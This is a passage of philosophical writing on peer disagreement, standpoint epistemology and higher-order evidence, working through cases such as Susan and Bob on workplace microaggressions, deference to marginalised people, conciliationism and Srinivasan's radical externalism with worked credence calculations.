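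Kristina Rolin replied in 2006 that people can criticise a partial view without having an impartial one themselves. On her *default and challenge* model, a person may hold a belief until someone challenges it, and must then defend the belief or change it. Like GIRP, her model does not require people to prove their reliability in advance. Engqvist objects that it makes justification depend on which challenges happen to arise, and does not connect justification to the world. For example, if Magnus talks only to people who share his opinion, he may never have to defend it.

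Engqvist's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief is *subjectively* justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs, and *objectively* justified if this fit also makes it likely to be true. Henry and Magnus are both subjectively justified, but only Henry is objectively justified, because a lack of schooling does in fact keep people of colour from the top job. So one can consistently hold that everyone's knowledge depends on their social position and that some positions lead to the truth more reliably.

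This removes the contradiction but does not help Henry and Magnus find out which of them is right. Magnus, like Henry, thinks his reasons make his answer likely to be true. Readers can see that Henry is objectively justified, but only because Engqvist has told them the facts of the story.

Antony uses "bias" to mean any tendency to favour some answers over others, and argues that people could not learn without such tendencies. On Noam Chomsky's theory, for example, the sentences children hear fit many possible grammars, and children master a language by the age of four because they are born disposed to consider only certain kinds. According to Antony, a bias does harm when it operates in the wrong context, as when someone uses a magician's bent coin to settle a bet. Feminists can therefore consistently criticise some biases and not others. But to identify the harmful ones, we still have to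 find out what conclusions they lead people to.

### Finding ground that both sides share

One way to judge who sees clearly without assuming the answer is to test biases by their results. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, describes how philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Sharyn Clough apply this approach to values in research. Anderson argues that a researcher who wants women to be free from sexual violence has reason to find out how much of it there is, and no reason to imagine that it has already stopped. She considers a value fruitful if it leads researchers to a wider range of evidence that could support or undermine any side of a controversy. Miriam Solomon adds that such tests show whether a value helps research, not whether it is morally right.

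Henry and Magnus could do something similar by splitting their dispute into questions whose answers they would both accept. They might ask how many people of colour in the city have the required degree, how many apply for management jobs, and how often the company interviews them compared with equally qualified white applicants. Each would write down his predictions before looking at the records. If Henry came closer on 18 of 20 questions, Magnus would have good reason to trust Henry's judgement on similar questions without assuming that Henry was right about racism. They would have to choose the questions together, since Henry might do better on questions about schools and Magnus on questions about the executives.

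A good record on such questions does not show that someone is a good judge of every related question. Henry might predict interview rates very accurately and still be wrong about whether the company owes anything to people whom bad schools failed. No record can settle that. People may also disagree about whether skill at predicting discrimination makes someone a better judge of fairness, just as Ann and Beth may disagree about which abilities help with ethics.

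Facts about who has had which experiences can also provide common ground. Magnus can accept that Henry attended a school with hardly any qualified teachers without first agreeing that racism is common. He probably also accepts that people generally know more about what they have lived through, since he relies on his own experience of the executives. If he replies that bitter experiences distort judgement, he should ask whether pleasant ones have distorted his own, and whether he would make the same objection if Henry's experiences supported his view.

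Longino's approach, which Rolin also discusses, relies on communities instead of individuals. A scientific community is objective to the degree that it has public places for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares standards, and treats its members as intellectual equals except where their expertise differs. This gives people with different biases a chance to correct one another. Critics point out that the approach does little for a researcher whose community falls short of the ideal. They also worry that a minority of racists or sexists could demand attention in the name of diversity.

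In some disputes, none of this will produce enough common ground. If Ann and Beth disagree about souls, they have no record to check for which of them has usually been right about them, and neither can point to an experience that the other would accept as an advantage. Under GIRP, each may keep her belief, but neither has an independent reason to become *more* confident on the ground that people like her see such matters clearly. If Ann says Beth's upbringing has blinded her, she is only repeating that Beth is wrong, and Beth can say the same about Ann's upbringing.

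## Disagreement between people in different social positions

Ann and Beth know much the same arguments about abortion, but people in different social positions often disagree about something that one of them has seen far more of. Suppose that Susan, who is Black, believes that racial microaggressions are common in her mostly white workplace. Microaggressions are small slights that express prejudice, often unintentionally. Susan has experienced many dismissive gestures and subtly derogatory comments there. Bob, a white colleague, insists that the workplace is free of racial bias and that she is misinterpreting what people do. How much should each of them change their confidence in response to the disagreement?

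Most of the advice in the literature on disagreement is for peers, and Susan and Bob are probably not peers on this question. On the strictest definition, peers share all their evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. Hardly any two people meet this standard, so philosophers usually count people as peers if they come close. Susan and Bob may not meet even this looser standard, because they have had different experiences at work. They may also differ in competence, since people get better at recognising a subtle slight by encountering many of them. If Bob tends to distrust what Black colleagues tell him, he will also misjudge evidence that he has heard.

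*Epistemic Peerhood and Standpoint Theory* argues that two people can be equally familiar with the evidence, equally intelligent and equally free from bias, but still not be equally likely to make a mistake. This happens when evaluating the evidence properly takes knowledge that comes from living on the margins of society. Suppose Susan and Bob both read an email that praises a new Black colleague for being "so articulate". Bob sees a compliment, but Susan has often heard the phrase from people who seemed surprised that a Black person could speak well.

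Everyone belongs to many groups at once. If race, gender, class, disability, age, religion, sexuality, nationality and language each had only two possible values, there would be 512 combinations, and a company with 300 employees might not contain two people who match on all nine. Some standpoint theorists conclude that strict peers are extremely rare on questions that involve social position. This follows only if all these differences matter to the question. For example, two wheelchair users of different religions can be peers about whether a door is too heavy.

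### Superiors, peers or neither

Toole's account of epistemic advantage suggests one response, which is to treat the better-placed person as an epistemic superior. Bob would then listen to Susan about microaggressions much as he listens to a mechanic about his car.

Critics of this response object that it turns a disagreement between colleagues into one between an expert and a novice, where the novice defers and the expert has no reason to revise. They point out that sociologists and anthropologists make progress because people in different positions correct one another. But a superior is only someone who is more likely to be right, and can still learn from the other person, as a mechanic can learn from a driver who has listened to the engine every day for a year.

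Another response is to stop calling people "peers" in such cases. This avoids a misleading word, but Susan and Bob still have to decide how much weight to give each other's opinions.

Finally, one could widen the definition of a peer. On a recent proposal, two people are peers on a question tied to social position if they are roughly equal in their practical access to a common pool of evidence, their ability and diligence in using it, and intellectual virtues such as a willingness to listen. The pool includes people's accounts of their own experiences. Someone who has never given birth can therefore be the peer of someone who has, even on questions that experience of childbirth bears on, if she can draw on what mothers have said. She could also try a TENS machine, which sends electric pulses through the skin and can imitate some of the pain of labour.

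Practical access requires more than being able to look something up. If only one of two researchers spent weeks watching teachers try out a new method, what she saw is not part of their shared evidence until she describes it. Even then, if her colleagues routinely dismiss what she tells them, they do not share her evidence in the relevant sense.

### The case against standing firm and against equal weight

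The same proposal includes three arguments against a steadfast response to such disagreements:

- Knowledge depends on social position, so people who keep their credences when someone in a different position disagrees miss a chance to learn from that person's experience.
- The prevailing beliefs in a society are usually those of its dominant groups. If everybody stands firm, these beliefs survive and marginalised people continue to go unheard.
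- People who stand firm may be mistaking their own partial view for an objective one.

Bob should take the first argument seriously, but it does not refute the steadfast view. Defenders of that view claim only that a peer's disagreement is not *in itself* a reason to revise one's opinion. Kelly, who defended such a view in 2005, could accept that Bob should revise his opinion if he learns that Susan has evidence he lacks.

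The second argument concerns the social effects of standing firm, which do not bear on how likely Bob is to be mistaken. Chaturvedi and Kashyap (2026), in *Conciliation without command*, criticise a related attempt to explain conciliation by what people who disagree owe one another, and prefer to explain it by evidence. If Bob read Susan's opinion in an anonymous survey, he would have no one to answer to, but her opinion would still be evidence.

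The third argument applies to conciliatory people as well. Bob could move halfway towards Susan and then mistake the midpoint for the objective view.

The case against equal weight starts from the idea that Susan has an insight Bob lacks. Peter van Inwagen and Michael Huemer have suggested that a person may give special weight to insights she cannot fully communicate. Richard Feldman replied that both sides can say this, because if Susan has incommunicable experiences, so does Bob. According to the proposal, though, their experiences are not equally relevant, because the dispute is about how people treat marginalised employees and only Susan is one.

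That answer is convincing in this case, because the alleged slights happen to Susan and not to Bob, and Bob can accept this without first agreeing that the slights are racist. But the answer shows only that Susan and Bob are not equally well placed to judge. The equal weight view requires equal weight only for people who are equally likely to be right, so it can weigh their opinions differently.

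### Giving a peer more weight than oneself

*Peer-Predominant Conciliationism* means giving a peer's opinion more weight than one's own, while still giving one's own some weight. According to the proposal, this is the right response if and only if (1) two or more peers disagree about a claim, (2) at least one of them belongs to a marginalised group and at least one to a privileged group, and (3) the marginalised peer has a standpoint, derived from experiences of marginalisation, that offers unique insight into the claim. The privileged peer should then give the marginalised peer's view more weight than his own.

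Suppose Susan's credence that microaggressions are common is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.2. If both give the two opinions equal weight, they meet at 0.55. If both give Susan's opinion three quarters of the weight, they meet at

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

Bob's credence rises by 0.525 and Susan's falls by 0.175, so he moves three times as far as she does. Susan's shift may still be too large, since the proposal allows her to adjust only minimally at first. If she gave Bob's opinion a twentieth of the weight, she would fall to 0.865, and they would still disagree unless Bob used the same weights. The proposal contains no figures and does not settle whether they should end up with the same credence.

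### Whether Susan and Bob are peers

The wide definition of peerhood is hard to reconcile with giving Susan's opinion extra weight. If her experiences are part of the shared evidence, and Bob is just as able and willing to use them, it is hard to see why her opinion should count for more than his. If they are not part of it, Bob lacks equal access to the evidence, and the two are not peers even in the wide sense.

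Perhaps Bob has access to Susan's evidence but has not used it. She would gladly describe what happened, but he has never asked. In that case he should give her opinion extra weight until he has heard her out, and then judge the evidence himself. This fits the proposal's remark that Susan's view has more weight "initially".

Two people can also be equally good judges of a subject in general while one is better placed to judge a particular case. Two football referees may be equally skilled, but if a player blocks one referee's view of a tackle, the other is more likely to be right about it. Similarly, Susan and Bob might be peers about most things at work, such as which managers are competent, but not about this.

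We can estimate how much weight Susan's opinion deserves without calling her a peer. Suppose that people in her position answer yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly 80 percent of the time, and people in Bob's position 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Over 100 questions, we should expect only Susan to be right on 32 (0.8 × 0.4 × 100) and only Bob to be right on 12 (0.2 × 0.6 × 100). Susan would then be right on 32 of the 44 questions they disagree about, or about 73 percent.

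This is almost exactly what they get by giving her opinion three quarters of the weight. But the calculation uses only ideas already accepted by Elga, who defends the equal weight view. His version asks you to consider how likely you would have thought each person was to be right if you had imagined the disagreement in advance. Peer-Predominant Conciliationism may therefore be more an application of Elga's rule to people who are not equally reliable than a new rule.

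### Whether Bob can move against his evidence

According to the proposal, Bob should give Susan's view more weight even if all his evidence supports his own. Taken literally, this would require him to believe something that his evidence counts against. But once Susan has spoken, her opinion is part of his evidence, and it gives him a reason to move away from the view that his *earlier* evidence supported.

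How strong a reason Susan's opinion gives Bob depends on how much more likely she is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. Bob's credence of 0.2 that microaggressions are common amounts to odds of 1 to 4. For her opinion to raise it to 0.725, he must think she would be about ten and a half times as likely to believe that microaggressions are common if they were common as if they were rare. He might think, for instance, that 84 percent of people in her position would believe it if microaggressions were common and 8 percent if they were rare. If he thinks the second figure is 30 percent, her opinion should raise his credence only to about 0.41.

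Bob should also ask whether 0.2 was a reasonable starting confidence. If colleagues rarely slight Susan in front of him, he would notice few microaggressions even if they were common, so his experience gives him almost no reason to think they are rare. If he had started at 0.5, even the weaker figures would raise his confidence to about 0.74.

Bob may still know things that Susan does not. Perhaps the manager who interrupts her also interrupts white staff in meetings she does not attend. If he tells her this, she has a reason to doubt that the interruptions are racial. Or perhaps he has heard colleagues mock her accent when she was out of the room and dismissed it as harmless teasing. In either case, they would learn more from exchanging these details than from comparing credences.

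Averaging credences is a poor way to combine different bodies of evidence. Suppose Susan and Bob both started with a credence of 0.5 in Susan's claim and responded correctly to separate experiences. Susan's evidence favours the claim by 9 to 1, and Bob's counts against it by 4 to 1. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, we can multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 4, or a credence of about 0.69. Susan's view counts for more because her evidence is stronger, and neither of them needs to consider anyone's race to calculate this.

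If Bob's evidence had instead supported a credence of 0.8 in Susan's claim, the combined odds would be 36 to 1, and both should be about 0.97 confident. Any weighted average of their credences would fall between 0.8 and 0.9.

### Counting the disagreement twice

Bob may have reason to be less confident in his judgment both because Susan disagrees with him and because white people may tend to overlook slights of this kind. Whether he can count both reasons depends on how he learned about the tendency.

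Suppose he first thinks that he and Susan are each right 80 percent of the time. Her disagreement raises his credence from 0.2 to 0.5. Later he reads a study that compared employees' reports with recordings of meetings and found that white staff were right only 60 percent of the time. His credence should now rise to about 0.73. He has not counted anything twice, because the study gives him information that Susan's disagreement did not.

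But his only reason for thinking that white people overlook these slights might be that they often disagree about them with Black colleagues such as Susan. He would then be counting her disagreement twice, once as evidence against his belief and once as evidence that he is too unreliable to hold it.

Susan would make a similar mistake if she concluded from Bob's disagreement that he is blind to racism, and ignored his opinion for that reason.

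David Enoch argues that when a peer disagrees with you, you may become less confident in your belief, in your own reliability and, to a greater degree, in your peer's reliability. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, objects that this is a kind of double counting, because a disagreement can be a reason to doubt your belief or a reason to consider your peer less reliable, but not both.

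This seems too strict. A disagreement shows that at least one person has made a mistake, so it can reasonably make Bob slightly less sure of his belief, his own reliability and Susan's. He goes wrong only if he trusts Susan less because she disagrees and then uses that lower trust to discount the same disagreement.

### Agreement within one's own group

Bob might be reassured to find that nine white colleagues agree with him. How much this should reassure him depends on whether all ten would have agreed even if they were wrong.

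If each is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their agreement counts against Susan's claim by about 58 to 1. Susan is right 80 percent of the time, but even after hearing from her, Bob should have a credence of only about 0.06 in her claim.

But the ten of them probably share a blind spot, since none of them is a target of the alleged slights. Suppose that all ten would deny the problem in half of the workplaces where microaggressions are rare, and in a quarter of those where they are common. Their agreement now counts against Susan's claim by only 2 to 1, and Bob's credence in her claim should be about 0.67. It would have been about 0.73 if he were the only one who disagreed with her, so the other nine lower it by only about 0.06.

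Susan should be equally careful about the people who agree with her. Three Black colleagues strengthen her case considerably if each describes different incidents, but very little if they are all relying on what Susan told them. A white colleague who has noticed the slights may strengthen it more than another friend who shares Susan's assumptions. If a Black colleague who attends the same meetings thinks Susan is mistaken, this should usually lower her confidence more than Bob's disagreement does, because that colleague is much closer to being her peer.

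### Deferring to marginalised people

If Bob gave Susan's opinion all the weight, he would adopt her credence of 0.9. This would be *deference*, which means recognising that someone is better placed to answer a question and accepting her judgement as your own. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole discuss a defence of deference by Pearlman and Williams. In their example, a non-binary person says it is harmful to mark all-gender toilets with whimsical pictures of mermaids or aliens. Pearlman and Williams hold that someone who is not non-binary should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons. On their account, a person who defers relies on the speaker's assurance and does not look into it further.

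People often defer to experts. Someone who accepts what climate scientists tell her could in principle study the subject and reach their conclusions herself, but she lacks the time. Tilton and Toole contrast this with *pure* deference, Sarah McGrath's term for deferring because one has no other way to reach the truth. They think many calls to defer to marginalised people assume that people in dominant positions cannot escape their ignorance of oppression.

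Walter and Mossner defend a version of that assumption, arguing that marginalised standpoints provide some knowledge that is "fundamentally affective", meaning that it depends on emotion, and that dominant people cannot obtain it even in principle. Larson, by contrast, argues that allies can attain the knowledge marginalised people have gained from a standpoint. Even if Walter and Mossner are right, Bob can count how often people interrupt Susan in meetings.

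Tilton and Toole think that habitual deference makes people intellectually lazy. Someone who accepts that the mermaid signs are harmful without understanding why cannot defend this conclusion to others and is unlikely to recognise a similar harm in a different form. Deference also leaves marginalised people to do all the work of getting things right. Tilton and Toole therefore recommend *inclusion* instead, in which people in dominant positions give marginalised people's testimony special weight on relevant topics, especially when it surprises them, but also ask what supports it. Milanovich similarly holds that the function of a critical standpoint is to interpret marginalised people's beliefs, not to accept them carelessly.

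These are good objections to ending an inquiry too soon, but they do not show how confident Bob should be in the meantime. He could adopt Susan's credence today and spend the next month finding out why she holds it, which would be better than moving to 0.725 and inquiring no further. Someone who has to order the toilet signs by tomorrow may do best to accept the non-binary person's judgment.

Tilton and Toole also cite Grandfathers for Yes, a group of older men who campaigned to repeal Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. If these men had deferred to women and kept quiet, the campaign would have lost some persuasive supporters. But their success is evidence that they were useful allies, not that they understood abortion better than men who deferred.

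### An excuse for ignorance

Deference can also be a way to avoid responsibility. Tilton calls such excuses "above my paygrade", and in the same paper she criticises a passage in *Down Girl*, Kate Manne's 2018 book about misogyny. Manne set out to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place, but concentrated on straight, white women who are not transgender. She explained that her privileged position limited what she could see, and that she would inevitably make a mess of it if she tried to go further.

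Tilton argues that this modest-sounding claim excuses people too easily, because if white people cannot help being ignorant of racism, nobody can blame them for it or expect them to learn. The philosopher Charles Mills argued instead that white people maintain much of this ignorance because they have an interest in not knowing.

Her best evidence that people can overcome such ignorance is a comparison of two white feminists. In 1975, Susan Brownmiller argued influentially that rape is a means of controlling women and not just random violence. But as Angela Davis pointed out, Brownmiller also relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Gerda Lerner had already criticised this myth in 1972 and explained how it went together with one about the sexual immorality of Black women. Brownmiller's race helps explain her mistake, but Lerner's example shows that it did not make the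 mistake inevitable.

Brownmiller would have had some reason to doubt her views on race and rape if she had reflected on her social position. Lerner had the same reason, but she made her criticism in a documentary history of Black women's lives, and her research for that book could outweigh that reason. Someone who says she is not qualified to judge a subject has at most explained why she should be unsure now, not why she should remain unsure.

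### Who gets deferred to

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Black philosopher, has a different worry about deference. He describes how Helen, a journalist who is not Black, was preparing to pitch an article that touched on Blackness but offered it to him because she felt she was not the right person to write it. Her offer may have been generous, but it went to a philosophy professor she already knew.

Táíwò argues that people usually defer to whoever is already in the room, and that the people in the room tend to be the most advantaged members of their group. He calls this a form of *elite capture*. Suppose a company's white executives want to know how it treats Black workers in its warehouse, and they ask the only Black director. She may know a great deal about racism in boardrooms, but she has never worked a night shift or asked a warehouse supervisor for time off. If the executives defer to her because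 she is Black, they may feel they have listened to the people affected when they haven't spoken to any of them.

Relying on a Black director to represent the warehouse workers is a problem of sampling as well as of justice. Her race is some evidence that she understands their situation, but her salary and office are evidence that she knows little about their daily lives. A white man who has worked beside them for ten years might answer more accurately. Her opinion may also differ systematically from theirs, and consulting other Black executives would not correct this.

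A rule of deference also doesn't help when marginalised people disagree with one another. If half of the Black warehouse workers think their supervisor is racist and the other half think he is rude to everyone, the executives cannot adopt both opinions and will have to ask what each group has seen.

### The conciliatory view today

Philosophers still disagree about whether people should conciliate, even in the simplest cases. Errol Lord wrote an "obituary" for the conciliatory view in 2014, and Jonathan Dixon said in 2024 that there was "no hope" for it. Justin replies by breaking the view into four claims: peers are people who are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs; they must judge a disagreement independently of the disputed reasoning; they should give each other's opinions equal weight; and evidence that someone is unreliable should change what they believe.

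Kelly objects to independence with an example. In Justin's version of it, Rory mentions a magazine article about the Black Death to Max, a colleague whose general knowledge of history is normally as good as hers. Max replies that the plague never happened. Surely Rory need not become much less confident that it did, but independence seems to prevent her from using her evidence for the plague to dismiss him.

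Justin answers that she has to set aside only the reasoning the disagreement calls into question. She considers Max a peer on what educated people commonly know about history, so she cannot rely on that knowledge, but she can rely on the article, which goes beyond it. On this reading, Susan could cite remarks colleagues made to her when Bob was absent, because she never considered him a peer about those. The answer is less satisfying if Max has also read the article, a problem Justin acknowledges but leaves open.

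Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the claim about equal weight commits peers to regarding all the credences they might adopt as equally likely to be correct, even before they learn that they disagree. Justin replies that this requirement applies only when peers actually disagree, and uses a calculation by Brandon Carey to show why actual disagreement is different. Suppose two copy editors agree and are right about 80 percent of texts, agree and are wrong about 10 percent, and disagree about the other 10 percent, where each is right half the time. Before they compare results on a text, each has an 85 percent chance of being right. If they then find that they disagree, this chance falls to 50 percent. The possibility of disagreement does not lower this chance, because it is present in every case.

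A disagreement can matter even if it is only an accident that nobody has voiced it, as in White's case of the missing Harvard students. If Bob's company has never hired a Black employee, but he knows that Black employees at similar companies usually report microaggressions, he should not take the lack of such reports at his own company as a sign that he is right.

Dixon's main objection is that the conciliatory view undermines itself. If peers who disagree should suspend judgement, and philosophers who are peers disagree about the conciliatory view, then its defenders should suspend judgement about it. Justin replies that the argument is weaker if people adjust their credences by degrees. If eight philosophers have a credence of 0.85 in the view, two have a credence of 0.1, and all ten adopt the average, each will have a credence of 0.7, which may still be high enough to count as believing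 it.

This shows only that the view *can* survive disagreement about itself, since the average would be below 0.5 if the ten philosophers were evenly divided. In *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, Gausselin develops another problem with a similar structure and argues that most replies to the self-undermining objection do not solve this new problem.

Justin thinks it is an open question whether evidence about our reliability should change our beliefs about the world at all. If it should, he thinks the conciliatory view probably follows. If it should not, Bob could ignore the study of how often white staff misjudge such things, but not what Susan tells him about the meetings he missed.

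## The case for keeping one's confidence, and doubts that come from prejudice

Bob could ignore the study if Ronald Dworkin was right. Dworkin thought that a belief is reasonable if the believer has good reasons for it, whatever else she learns about herself. If Bob has good reasons to think that his workplace is free of bias, the fact that other white employees often misjudge such things does not make his reasons worse. If he has no good reasons, he should give up the belief whatever the study found. Similarly, being a woman may explain why Abby finds certain arguments about abortion persuasive, but the arguments would be just as good or bad if they had persuaded a man. If her life has led her to good ones, she can, in Dworkin's phrase, "count it as a piece of luck".

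Vavova objects that this would let people ignore overwhelming evidence of error. Someone who discovers that her biology textbook is badly out of date should doubt what she learned from it. A layperson who thinks the dinosaur Barosaurus was small and lithe should change her mind when she hears that experts think it was big and heavy, even if she happens to be right. The hypnotist's victim should doubt that Portland is the capital of Maine, just as she should if an atlas named a different city.

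Dworkin's defenders can explain most of these examples without giving up the view. The experts' opinion is evidence about the dinosaur, the reader of the old textbook may have had no other support for what she believed, and the hypnotised person never had a good reason at all. Cases are harder to explain when someone's reasons are good and the evidence of error is misleading. If the medical resident who has been awake for 36 hours has diagnosed his patient correctly, Dworkin's view allows him to ignore the nurse's warning and prescribe the drugs with full confidence. Vavova thinks that results like this are absurd, but Dworkin accepts them.

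### Kelly's early view and why he changed it

Kelly took a similar position on disagreement in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argued that two equally able people who study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions need not both suspend judgement, even though their positions may look symmetrical. Their positions were symmetrical only until they assessed the evidence, and if one of them did this well and the other badly, that difference is relevant. The one who did well need not think she is the better judge in general, only that she has done better this time, since two equally strong chess players do not always draw.

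The person who misjudged the evidence can think the same about himself, as Kelly accepted. On Kelly's early view, often called the *right reasons view*, the person who judged the evidence correctly may rationally keep his confidence and the other may not, even if they feel equally sure.

Kelly also argued that the amount of disagreement about a question can depend on accidents. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, the survivors' agreement would give them no new reason for confidence. Similarly, universities excluded women for centuries, so their scholars' agreement partly reflected whom they had admitted. But the example shows only that agreement can be worthless when dissenters have been removed, not that a woman's dissent would have been worthless if she had been there to voice it.

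In his later work, Kelly gives up the right reasons view because people cannot simply see which of them has judged the evidence correctly. He compares disagreement to choosing between two job offers while drunk. A drunk person may weigh the reasons for each job perfectly, but she should be less confident of her choice than if she were sober, because she knows drink often spoils such decisions. Her drunkenness is not a reason for or against either job. In the same way, a rich man's wealth could be a reason for him to be less confident in his view of a tax cut. But on Kelly's Total Evidence View, he is still entitled to more confidence if he has read the figures correctly.

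Another argument for standing firm comes from probability theory. Before take-off, Aisha can ask how likely she would be to have enough fuel if her gauges gave certain readings. Her answer should not depend on how well her brain will work in thin air, because that does not affect the fuel. By the standard rule for learning from evidence, she should adopt that answer when she sees the readings and keep it when she learns about the altitude. Calibration avoids this conclusion by treating her judgement as a reading on an instrument. But *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this does not fit the usual explanation of why Aisha should lose confidence, that she has become unsure what her evidence supports. This is more a problem for the explanation than for the advice to lose confidence, and the paper suggests a way to keep the instrument model without that explanation.

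### A justified belief and a bad habit

Philosophers say that new evidence *defeats* a belief when it removes the belief's justification. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that higher-order evidence cannot always do this. In one of her examples, a climber in the Himalayas is about to descend a long cliff by rope and has checked several times that the anchor is sound and the rope long enough. Then she learns that she may have altitude sickness, which could have impaired her reasoning, as thin air could impair Aisha's. Most philosophers think that she is no longer justified in believing that the anchor and rope are safe, even if her checks were faultless.

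Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a belief is justified if a person reaches it by following correct rules. The rules the climber followed in checking her equipment require her to believe that she is safe. If the news about altitude sickness defeats this belief, another correct rule must require her to suspend judgement when she has strong evidence that her reasoning was flawed. These rules conflict, and Lasonen-Aarnio finds a problem with each way of resolving this.

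One could combine the rules and their exceptions into a single rule, but evidence of error takes so many forms that such a rule might be too complicated to guide anyone. One could accept that the climber will be irrational whatever she does, but then it is hard to explain why suspending judgement would be the better choice. Or one could rank the rules so that the cautious one takes priority, but the climber might get evidence that she has ranked them wrongly. She would then need a further rule to deal with that evidence, and so on without end.

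Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it is not. A person may have good reason to believe that a rule is flawed and still be right to follow it. She had argued in *Unreasonable knowledge* (2010) that people can sometimes keep *knowledge* despite strong misleading evidence.

She still calls people like the climber unreasonable, because a disposition to ignore evidence of one's own mistakes usually leads away from the truth. A nurse who never reads labels may give a patient the right drug, but her hospital should still worry about her. Similarly, a rich economist who has read the tax figures correctly could be justified in believing what they show and still deserve criticism for brushing aside the suggestion that his wealth has biased him.

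The cost is that a person could be justified in believing something while also being justified in thinking that the belief is probably unreasonable. Suppose the climber is 95 percent confident that the anchor is sound, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her reasoning about it was flawed. Her overall confidence should be the average of how confident she would be in each case. Even if she would be certain of the anchor on learning that she had reasoned well, she would have to be 90 percent confident of it on learning that she had reasoned badly:

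0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

But if she had reasoned badly, so much confidence would be hard to justify. If flawed checks are right only half the time, she should be 75 percent confident overall.

A natural reply to Lasonen-Aarnio is that higher-order evidence is just more evidence, and that people should believe whatever all their evidence supports. She answers with the example of a drug that makes people bad at working out what their evidence supports. People who learn that they have taken it have reason to doubt any conclusion they reach, including their conclusion about how to allow for the drug. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, points out that some theories of defeat avoid Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument but still face two other problems she raises. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* also responds to her argument.

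Her argument is strongest against the idea that evidence of error can defeat *any* belief. Race, gender and class seldom do as much damage as the drug in her example. Wealth may distort how a man reads tax figures without affecting his ability to lower his confidence by ten points. So even if she is right that defeat has limits, he may still have to take account of his wealth.

### Nour and Charles

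The misleading evidence in these examples comes from altitude or drugs, but it can also come from an unjust society. Amia Srinivasan argues that people may sometimes ignore it when it does. Her first case in *Radical Externalism* is Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a friend's home. Her friend's father is generous and friendly, but she comes away with a strong feeling that he is racist. She cannot name anything he did wrong and says she "just knows". In fact, he thinks of Arabs as fanatical and backward, and he treated her slightly differently than he would have treated another guest. Nour reliably picks up on such differences, though she does not know that she does.

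Charles, a young man from a working-class family, has just become a fellow of an Oxford college. The Warden, who runs the college, assures Charles that he will be welcome and mentions that he is from a working-class family himself. Another fellow expresses surprise that someone from a state school is so well spoken. Others sing the boating song of Eton, an expensive private school, while Charles sits in silence. He also hears that they call him "Chavvy Charles", from an insulting British word for working-class people. He tells the Warden, who laughs and says that Charles is oversensitive because of his background. Charles still believes that the college is classist. He is right, and he reliably recognises classism. The Warden suffers from false consciousness, which Charles has never heard of.

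Srinivasan thinks that both beliefs are justified and amount to knowledge. She uses this to defend *externalism*, the view that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer cannot discover by reflection, such as how reliably they form beliefs of that kind. According to *internalism*, justification depends only on things the believer can discover by reflection, such as their reasons and how the world seems to them.

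Srinivasan's third case is Radha, who lives in rural India and whose husband often beats her. Everyone she knows says that a disobedient wife deserves this, and after much thought she agrees. Srinivasan thinks that nobody should blame Radha for her belief, but that it is not justified, because the society around her has cut her off from the truth. By contrast, many philosophers say that a brain in a vat is justified in believing it has hands, since it is doing as well as it can with its experiences.

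Charles's case matters most for higher-order evidence, because the Warden is in effect telling him "you just believe that because you are working class". Srinivasan compares him with Mary, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery. An assistant tells her that a hidden red lamp would make a sculpture of any colour look red. There is no lamp, and the assistant is part of a hoax by artists, but Mary does not know this. She ignores the assistant and still believes the sculpture is red. Most philosophers think she is no longer justified, and many externalists have adjusted their theories to agree. Srinivasan sees no relevant difference between Mary and Charles, so she thinks either both are justified or neither is.

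Srinivasan suggests that we judge the two differently because Charles lives under *bad ideology*, meaning widespread false beliefs that sustain an oppressive society and are sustained by it. In such a society, we care less about whether someone has thought carefully and more about whether their way of thinking can reach the truth despite the ideology. She admits that Charles is a little dogmatic, and that he would be better off if he could explain the Warden's mistake.

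Her verdict does not settle how confident Charles should be. If his credence fell from 0.95 to 0.85 after he spoke to the Warden, he would still believe that the college was classist, and might still be justified. So her case could show that he may keep his belief without showing that he should remain as confident in it as he was before the Warden's remark.

### Two replies to Srinivasan

Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, agrees with Srinivasan about Nour, Charles and Radha but argues that each of their cases differs from the traditional case she compares it with. In Mary's case, Schwarz supposes that about one in a thousand things that look red are white things under red light, so Mary starts out 99.9 percent confident that the sculpture is red. But an assistant would hardly ever tell her about a hidden lamp if there were none. If the chance of this is one in ten thousand,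 and the chance that the assistant would mention a real lamp is 90 percent, her confidence should fall to about 10 percent once the assistant tells her about one.

Charles already has reason to distrust the Warden's assurances, because the first one turned out to be wrong. Suppose the incidents have made him 99.9 percent confident that the college is classist. A Warden who failed to notice the problem before is likely to deny it again. If there is a 90 percent chance that he would deny classism at a college without it, and a 70 percent chance that he would deny it at a classist one, Charles should still be about 99.87 percent confident after hearing the denial.

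This calculation assumes that Charles has read the incidents correctly, which the Warden denies. Under Independence, he should not rely on that reading to dismiss the Warden. But he can rely on facts they both accept, such as the nickname, and ask whether people who have never met him would find it insulting. He can also point out that the Warden has the college's reputation to protect. These reasons do not depend on Charles's sensitivity to classism, and they justify remaining fairly confident, though perhaps not 99.87 percent confident.

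Nour has no such facts to point to, but nobody has given her any reason to think she is mistaken either, so Vavova's principle does not require her to lose confidence. Schwarz adds that it is not strange to pick up on cues one cannot describe. If Nour's brother had Asperger's syndrome and she correctly sensed that her host had it too, her belief would seem just as justified, though no oppressive ideology would be involved. Schwarz contrasts her with Norman, a character in an older thought experiment who has a reliable but unexplained power to sense where the American president is. Norman should distrust his hunches, because he knows that people usually learn such things through their senses.

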